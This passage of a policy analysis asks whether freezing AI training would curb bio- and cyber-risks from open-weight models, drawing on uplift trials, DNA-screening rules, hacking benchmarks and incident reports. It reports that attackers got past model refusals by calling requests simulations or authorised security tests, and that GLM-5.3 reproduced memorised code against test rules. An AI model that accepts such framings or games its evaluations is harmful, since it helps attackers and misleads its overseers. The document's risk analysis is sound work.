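AI made a much bigger difference in a study of computer-based tasks by researchers from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio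 of odds.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the usual safeguards.

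AI gave no advantage on one virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Everyone doing the task had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's potential benefit. The result is less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. If their explanation is right, much of AI's value to novices comes from finding the right information.

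In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which people planned on paper how they would acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe notable gains, which they say contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also point out that some earlier studies of this kind had only eight to ten participants. In one of Anthropic's first 2025 trials, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

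### Why AI helped less at the bench

Both large studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the models can't explain the difference. The small number of successes in the Active Site trial can't fully explain it either, because that trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on paper.

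This seems to be largely because beginners can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

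A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had similar problems. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. While preparing the trial, the team had also tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

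People also got less out of the models than they could have. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. Using AI more did not make people more likely to grow cells successfully.

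People could close some of this gap without a better model. Active Site gave its participants four hours of training in using AI, whereas during a freeze people would have years to learn what a downloaded model does well.

### Comparing the tested models with today's open-weight ones

The models in these trials were closed, but by April 2026 open-weight models had overtaken them in general ability. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, today's best are about as capable as the closed models of June 2026, which came out ten months after the trial ended. The trial's mild result is therefore little evidence of how safe it would be to leave today's open-weight models in circulation.

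Closed models have also improved at biology. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI put their April 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in equivalent risk categories. Both companies judged that the models gave meaningful help to people with some technical background, but not help equivalent to an expert's in developing new catastrophic weapons. AISI has reported that open-weight models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months. If the same lag holds for biology, open-weight models would reach this level between August and December 2026, though nobody has measured whether they have.

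New trials could settle the matter, but they are slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. That would be tolerable for closed models, because a developer could tighten the safeguards if a later trial gave worrying results. The proposal explicitly excludes irreversible releases, of which published weights are the obvious example.

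A freeze would give researchers time to catch up, since the best models would stop changing. Researchers could run a long trial on the same open-weight models that people were using, but if the results were alarming, it would be too late to withdraw the models.

### How much depends on hands-on skill

Through practice, biologists learn many things that they find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise unhealthy cells. Many people have hoped that the need for this tacit knowledge would keep biological weapons out of reach of anyone who had only read instructions.

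In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, as well as past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

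If they are right, every freeze now under discussion would come too late, because one of the three models was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. But they assessed what the models wrote and did not watch a beginner try to follow it. The bomb-maker is also a weak precedent, because we can't tell from one success how many similar people failed, and because chemicals, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive.

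The Active Site results partly support both sides. Most beginners failed even with models considerably better than those Brent and McKelvey used, which suggests that accurate instructions are not enough. But the beginners did surprisingly well at growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. More than half of them managed it without any AI.

They did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models gave them wrong facts. Better models could remove that obstacle. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a closed model for the life sciences. Teran reports that some of its largest gains over GPT-5.4 were in designing materials for assembling DNA. A freeze could help here if it began before open-weight models became similarly reliable and also stopped them from catching up.

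### Help for trained biologists

Trained biologists may be better people to test than beginners. They already have the manual skills, know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so AI might help them past the last obstacle long before it could take a beginner through the whole process.

Anthropic has tested whether its models help trained biologists with written tasks. Access to Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the performance of PhD-level biologists on a task about reconstructing a virus. In a later trial, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. No one appears to have published a trial in which trained biologists used AI while doing laboratory work. Such a trial would be hard to run because, according to METR, experts are harder to recruit than novices, success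 is harder to define when the research is new, and work with possible military uses needs closer oversight.

Without such a trial, we can't tell whether beginners or trained biologists add more to the risk. There are far fewer biologists, and they usually have careers to lose, but each would need much less help. A freeze early enough to keep useful help from beginners could still come too late to keep it from people with a biology degree, since a weaker model may be enough for them.

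### Specialised biology models

Chatbots might let more people make a known virus, whereas AI models trained on protein or genetic sequences might let skilled people make something more dangerous than they could have designed themselves.

A limit on computation would not cover many of these tools. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that training the protein model AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might now cost as little as $50,000. The lower figure is a tenth of the price of the 16 chips that the 2025 draft treaty would let anyone run without inspection. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as the newer AlphaFold 3, in four months. The computation used for leading biology models is growing two- to fourfold each year, so a limit would eventually cover the largest models. But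 Teran reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large general biology models at specific tasks.

Data may limit biology models more than computation does. AlphaFold 2 learned from a public collection of protein structures that took decades of research and roughly $12 billion to assemble. Biology models still struggle to predict how mutations affect viruses, particularly viruses very different from those in their training data. Righetti and colleagues think data is probably a strong constraint, so they favour restricting access to the most dangerous new datasets, but they acknowledge that some harmful abilities might need little data. Fewer than 2.5% of biology model releases came with safety tests, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed such testing.

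AI agents are reducing how much biology and programming people need to know to use biology tools well. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites tests in which agents could already choose and operate several of these tools at a basic level. Agents can also help people fine-tune a biology model on data its makers had left out. The brief warns that safeguards built into the tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may bypass or disable them.

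Developers of closed agents can refuse such work, and Teran's interviewees complained that safeguards often blocked legitimate research. Someone running an open-weight agent could remove those safeguards. A freeze would hold the agent's own abilities roughly steady, but the tools it operates could keep improving because the freeze wouldn't cover most of them.

Automation could also reduce the need for laboratory skills. OpenAI's GPT-5 has designed and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. Such laboratories can still do only particular procedures and can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does. Teran expects that within two to five years some may design, test and improve biological molecules in a continuous cycle, which could remove the need for laboratory expertise. None of the proposed limits on AI training would stop companies from building these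 laboratories, so the protection that comes from needing tacit knowledge could weaken even during a freeze.

### Screening DNA orders

A digital design from an AI model is harmless until someone makes it. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders. The supplier's software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff follow up suspicious matches and verify the customer. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, so it can reduce the danger from models that are already public.

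AI can make screening harder by redesigning a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its function stays the same. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found that existing screening software could not reliably detect such sequences. They then helped to upgrade the software, which greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to still work. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that upgraded software can detect some redesigned sequences, including some that arrive in fragments. Neither result guarantees that screening will catch designs made with future tools. Some researchers want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking whether it resembles known threats.

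Until November 2026, screening in the United States was voluntary. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, using software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

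The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. Machines already in use are a weak point because the government only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back.

The biggest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt if they take no federal money. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market. The standards agency also has a lot of work to do before the policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it is not guaranteed enough money to do it.

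Biosecurity experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new US rules on synthetic DNA, broadly welcomed the rules but pointed to further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that people could exploit the minimum length by spreading purchases among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch, and that the rules apply only in the United States.

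Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on rules of their own, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers. Coverage is still incomplete. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, set a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Meeting it could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers open to a buyer who knew which ones to approach, so they also want to keep outsiders from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

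A freeze could give these defences time to improve. If open-weight models stay six months behind closed ones, they will match the closed models of April 2027 by October 2027, when the American policy takes full effect. A freeze that began today and banned further publication would keep most of that progress from reaching the public. Governments would still have to prepare for pathogens that screening misses. Gronvall wants them to spend more on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

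## Cyberattacks: tests of what open-weight models can do

Researchers can test a model's ability to hack more directly than its ability to help make a biological weapon. They can copy a real program onto their own machines, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in, but they can't safely ask volunteers to build a pandemic virus. Since August 2026, several groups have run such hacking tests on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by giving an existing model more post-training. Its weights are public, so a freeze agreed now would leave it in circulation.

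### The two-week delay

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. For two weeks, only selected security partners could use it, in environments that Z.ai controlled, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets people use and change them for almost any purpose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their best hacking models.

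Z.ai presented the release as helpful to defenders. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights.

GLM-5.3 had already been trained, so a treaty that took effect during those two weeks would have kept it from the public only if the treaty banned publication.

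### The patch gap

When someone reports a flaw in a program, the developers write a fix, test it and send it to users in an update. If the program is open source, as the Firefox browser is, the fix often appears in the public code before the update reaches anyone. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong while everybody is still running the flawed version. The time between when a fix is published and when users receive it is called the patch gap.

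Security experts have long known about this weakness, but few attackers could use it because turning a fix into a working attack took a lot of time and expertise, or access to one of the best closed models. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do the work instead (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

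### Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox and Chrome

The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of release. The model had to produce a webpage that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. The team ran the attacks in an offline copy of the real environment, so no users were at risk.

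GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation. An attacker who can read files this way could also steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in, and use them to impersonate the victims on some online services. Firefox has about 200 million users.

A beginner with only $1,000 could not have repeated the Firefox work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on it in total, including early tests and building a realistic environment. However, most of the preparation only has to be done once. A criminal group could pay for it and then attack each new version cheaply, or sell the finished tools to people who could not have built them.

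Firefox has several layers of protection, and a flaw from the patch gap was not enough to get through all of them. Every attack on the most recent versions also used a second flaw, which nobody had published. The researchers reported this second flaw to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it in version 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder, since an attacker would now need another way past the same protection.

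GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those attempts as well. They warn against reading much into this, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. Their example of a stronger model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score shows that it can make some use of flaws in Chrome, but breaking one component in a benchmark is easier than getting through the whole browser.

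Closed software may not be much safer. Its makers publish updates without the source code, but AI is getting better at turning a finished program back into readable code. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can use this method to find the flaws that Windows updates fix. Ament and colleagues had not tried it with an open-weight model.

The patch gap would keep reopening during a freeze. A list of known flaws loses its value as people install updates, but a model that can work backwards from fixes gets new material every time a developer publishes one, and can use it without improving. If every AI company stopped training today, GLM-5.3 could still work backwards from next month's Firefox fixes, although it would probably also have to find a replacement for the second flaw that Mozilla has now repaired.

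### Other tests of GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues, who reached a similar view in their own tests. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that in those tests GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. These figures are fairly close, though readers might suspect Fasano and colleagues of exaggerating because they work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and loses customers to free ones. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

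Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, has also checked the improvement that Z.ai claimed over GLM-5.2. In results published on 30 October, it found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own measurements.

Writing one attack is only part of breaking into an organisation. An intruder usually has to get into one machine, use it to reach others, find the valuable data and get it out. The security company Irregular tests whether models can do this with 13 scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once each, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from a single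 compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

The model failed every attempt at ten of the 13 scenarios and succeeded at least once in the other three. Counting a single success is realistic for judging attacks, since a criminal can run the model repeatedly and needs only one success per victim, but it is generous for judging defense, which has to work reliably. Each failed attack on a real company might also set off an alarm.

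In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of that code in training. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it had partly relied on its memory of the original, which makes a planted change easier to spot, so scores on such tests may overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar code. Epoch AI's experiment avoids this problem because Mozilla published the fixes after Z.ai had finished training the model. Irregular's rules for the planted-flaw tests did not forbid relying on memory. The word "cheated" in Pogorelec's title refers to a different set of tests, in which the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory although Irregular had forbidden it.

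Across all these tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards did little or nothing to stop people from using it for attacks.

The results agree well enough to conclude that released models are already useful for hacking, including for work that recently required an expert. It is less clear from the tests how much harm follows. Stolen passwords and company data can ruin people and businesses, but none of the tests involved anything like shutting down a country's power supply.

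### Capabilities that only closed models have shown

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took AISI and the security firm SpecterOps five months to design, build and secure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

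Earlier networks had contained a weak path that the builders had put there for models to find. Zero Energy had none, so a model could get in only through a weakness that the builders had overlooked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models nevertheless broke in every time they completed a run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

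| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, instead of only trying known tools one after another. AISI had not seen this in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

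Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the set-up also gave the models a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the network was still hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next.

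Irregular measured a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On the scenarios it had used for GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's view that its own result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as hardened. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, but a company whose staff were watching for intruders would be harder to attack.

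No open-weight model has shown this ability yet, but AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. GLM-5.3 would probably fail Zero Energy, because GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own comparison but never solved Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is harder to predict, because the results include neither it nor Mythos 5, the closed model it matched in other AISI tests.

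A freeze could therefore probably still prevent an important kind of misuse. For now, anyone who wants a model to break into a fairly well-defended network without human help seems to need a closed model, and has to get past its developer's safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, one will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. After that, anyone with enough chips could run such a model in private, perhaps for a few hundred dollars per attack.

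To prevent this, a freeze would have to start before then and stop other developers from catching up. A record ban would let them equal GPT-6.2 Astra, so a size cap with a ban on publication would work much better. Even then, companies would have to protect the closed weights from theft throughout the freeze, and inspectors would have to limit post-training.

An article on the legal and security site Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. The argument is strong for Mythos 5, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good and anyone can download it, though few people own the hardware to run it. The argument is weaker for capabilities that no one has published. Governments can't get Kimi K3.1 Pro back, but they might still keep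 more capable models out of circulation for a few years, which would give people valuable time to repair their networks.

### Early access and faster updates

Defenders have already had one short grace period of this kind. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it did not put the model on general sale but gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). They used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The defenders had less than five months before Z.ai published weights with abilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview.

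Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. The fixing, at least, seems to have become much faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month.

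Each of those fixes also reveals where a flaw was. Early access for defenders can therefore give attackers with an open-weight model more opportunities, unless the updates go out quickly. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready for release, move them faster from test versions to the main release, and avoid publishing several fixes at once when an attacker could combine the flaws.

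Firefox and Chrome now both issue weekly updates, which helps, but probably not enough. If a developer publishes a fix at a random moment and includes it in the next weekly update, the fix will be public for three and a half days on average before the update comes out. GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Even under these favourable assumptions, about five in seven fixes would be public for more than 48 hours before the update, and many people take several more days to restart their browser.

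Other organisations respond far more slowly. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. A browser can update itself that quickly, but a hospital that has to test each update on its scanners, or a factory that can stop its machines only twice a year, will find it very hard.

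Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whose argument appears in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One reason is probably that defenders' mistakes can damage their own systems. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes somebody else's server, but a bank that lets an agent rewrite its payment system overnight may be unable to process payments the next day.

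Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American closed models had declined to help, Axios reports. Presumably, their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's questions from an attacker's. A ban on possessing such open-weight models, like the one in the US bill, would take them away from defenders like Hugging Face but not from criminals, who would keep their copies.

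Under a freeze with a publication ban, defenders could search their software for flaws with models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, while attackers would have only Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders could also plan for attackers whose models no longer improve, whereas now an organisation that secures itself against this year's models has to start again with next year's.

### Tests without defenders

Most of these tests do not include human defenders. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI cautioned that its networks lacked active defenders and many of the usual defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but could not say how it would do against better protected ones. Zero Energy answered part of that question by adding stronger security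 controls, but left open how models would do against human defenders.

How much this matters depends on whether models can avoid detection, and the limited evidence suggests that they have improved less at this than at breaking in. In Irregular's separate exercises on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra did far better on the full attack scenarios. An alert security team may therefore still catch many AI attacks. A small company without such a team does not benefit, and neither does a Firefox user, because an attack through a webpage can be over before anyone looks.

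Tests can also make models look weaker than they are. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens per run, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so a patient attacker could get further by buying more tokens. Attackers can also build on each other's work. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used another model's progress on the same system, which saved time and money. RAND's researchers think that models will soon do so well against passive targets that we will learn little from the results, and they want future tests to include defenders who fight back.

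Until somebody runs such tests on open-weight models, the main way to check the laboratory results is to look at real attacks. By early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. In November, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed it partly to cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were already well known.

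## Hacking with AI outside the laboratory: incident reports

Criminals and spies have used AI in many real break-ins since 2025. In the best-documented cases, they reached the model through somebody else's online service, even when it was an open-weight model they could have downloaded. This matters for a freeze because a service's operator can cut off an attacker, but not one who runs a private copy. However, investigators are much less likely to hear about the use of private copies, so the published cases may underrepresent it.

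### Claude, Codex and Cursor

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. They tried to break into about 30 companies and government organisations that September and succeeded in a few cases, according to *Chinese spies used Claude to break into critical orgs*. A person chose the targets, and a framework built by the hackers divided the attacks into tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. According to Anthropic's report, quoted by TheBlaze, the AI carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations".

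*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes how independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's claim that this was an unprecedented automated attack. The percentage is also hard to interpret. It counts operations during the attacks, so it presumably leaves out the work of building the framework. Claude might have achieved much less without that framework.

Smith (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. A case from 2026 partly supports this warning. *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex* describes an attacker who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to make up for a lack of technical expertise. The attacker accidentally left full logs of more than 1,000 sessions on a hacked server, and the server's operator passed them to researchers. *CyberXero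 Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that hackers in another campaign used Claude Code to steal more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations.

Other attackers were already skilled and used AI to save time. A Russian-speaking extortion group called Aur0ra used the AI agent in the programming tool Cursor in attacks on seven companies. Many of the commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* cites an analyst's estimate that the AI made them 30 to 50% faster.

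Hackers could often get past the safeguards on these services easily by lying about what they were doing. Aur0ra's hackers told the agent that they were running a simulation, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Partners of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, used a similar tactic on a larger scale. They used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. When a model refused a request, they rewrote it as an authorised security test. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that they targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

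For each of those victims, a person wrote the instructions and reviewed every step, while the AI carried out the break-in. The attackers got in mostly through known flaws in remote-access software. Once they were inside, reused passwords helped them most. In one case, a single password opened the company's servers, backups and security systems. The attackers' own logs show mixed results against the security software that large companies use.

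None of this required a model better than those already on sale, and a freeze that allows inference would leave them on sale. Attackers who can get around a closed model's safeguards have little reason to buy the hardware to run an open-weight one.

### DeepSeek and Qwen

Attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that requested commands from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and ran them on the infected computer. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, which could in principle have blocked the requests.

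Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published a much more detailed account of an attacker in Zhuhai, China. The attacker gave DeepSeek's model control of an agent program and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the record of one session from May 2026, which shows how far the model got by itself.

The model first chose a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, downloaded public attack code and found 84 servers to try. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The model dropped Langflow as a waste of time, compared ten other kinds of software and chose n8n, which companies use to automate office tasks. It checked about 40 servers and found three with vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and none of the three had one.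 A scan of more than 50 other servers found no such form either.

The same attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), a summary for security professionals, credits the AI agent with stealing the data, but Unit 42's report lists the theft among the manual operations. The open-weight model did not break into any organisation, though anyone who relied on the summary would think it had broken into three almost unaided.

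Unit 42 thinks the AI came close to succeeding, since the attack would have worked on targets with weaker settings. It also thinks the attacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. The attacker had tried American models as well, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and OpenAI disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. The closed model's safeguards seem to have worked, but the attacker used DeepSeek instead.

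A few months later, a Chinese-speaking hacker did much better with a mixture of models. From 25 September 2026, the hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into those of about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker "did almost none of the work", according to *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026). *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the agents mainly attacked online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

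Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of DeepSeek and Claude Code, or roughly $50 per break-in. The hacker broke into about one in 12 of the targeted websites. That is a poor rate for someone trying to get into a particular company, but a very profitable one for someone who doesn't care which company it is. We don't know how the hacker divided the work between the two models, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek alone would have been enough.

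The table compares five of these cases.

| Attack | Model | What the AI did | What people did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Most of the operations during the attacks | Chose the targets and built the framework | A few of about 30 targets breached |
| Inexperienced hacker, 2026 | Claude and Codex (closed) | Supplied the missing expertise | Directed the agents over many sessions | 14 companies breached |
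| Ransomware partners, 2026 | Commercial models through OpenRouter | Carried out the break-ins | Wrote instructions and reviewed each step | Data stolen; an estimated 62 organisations targeted |
| Attacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight, online service) | Chose targets and tried attacks, which failed | Broke into other systems by hand | Data stolen from three organisations, all by hand |
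| Website campaign, 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight) and Claude (closed) | Nearly everything | Set the task and paid for it | About 100 companies breached |

The known harm is stolen data and extortion, far short of a catastrophe. A freeze could have prevented these attacks only if it had begun before the models came out. It might have stopped such campaigns from getting better, but at $50 per break-in they are already cheap enough to spread.

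### Black October

In October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, lists GitLab, where many companies store their code, and the programming language PHP among the affected software. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites and that its two flaws had existed for about a decade before researchers used AI to help find them.

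Attackers started using the PHP flaws almost at once. On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had seen no attacks using them. Five days later it added them to its list of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. The attackers may have used AI to turn the announcement into working attack code that quickly, but skilled people have often done the same without it.

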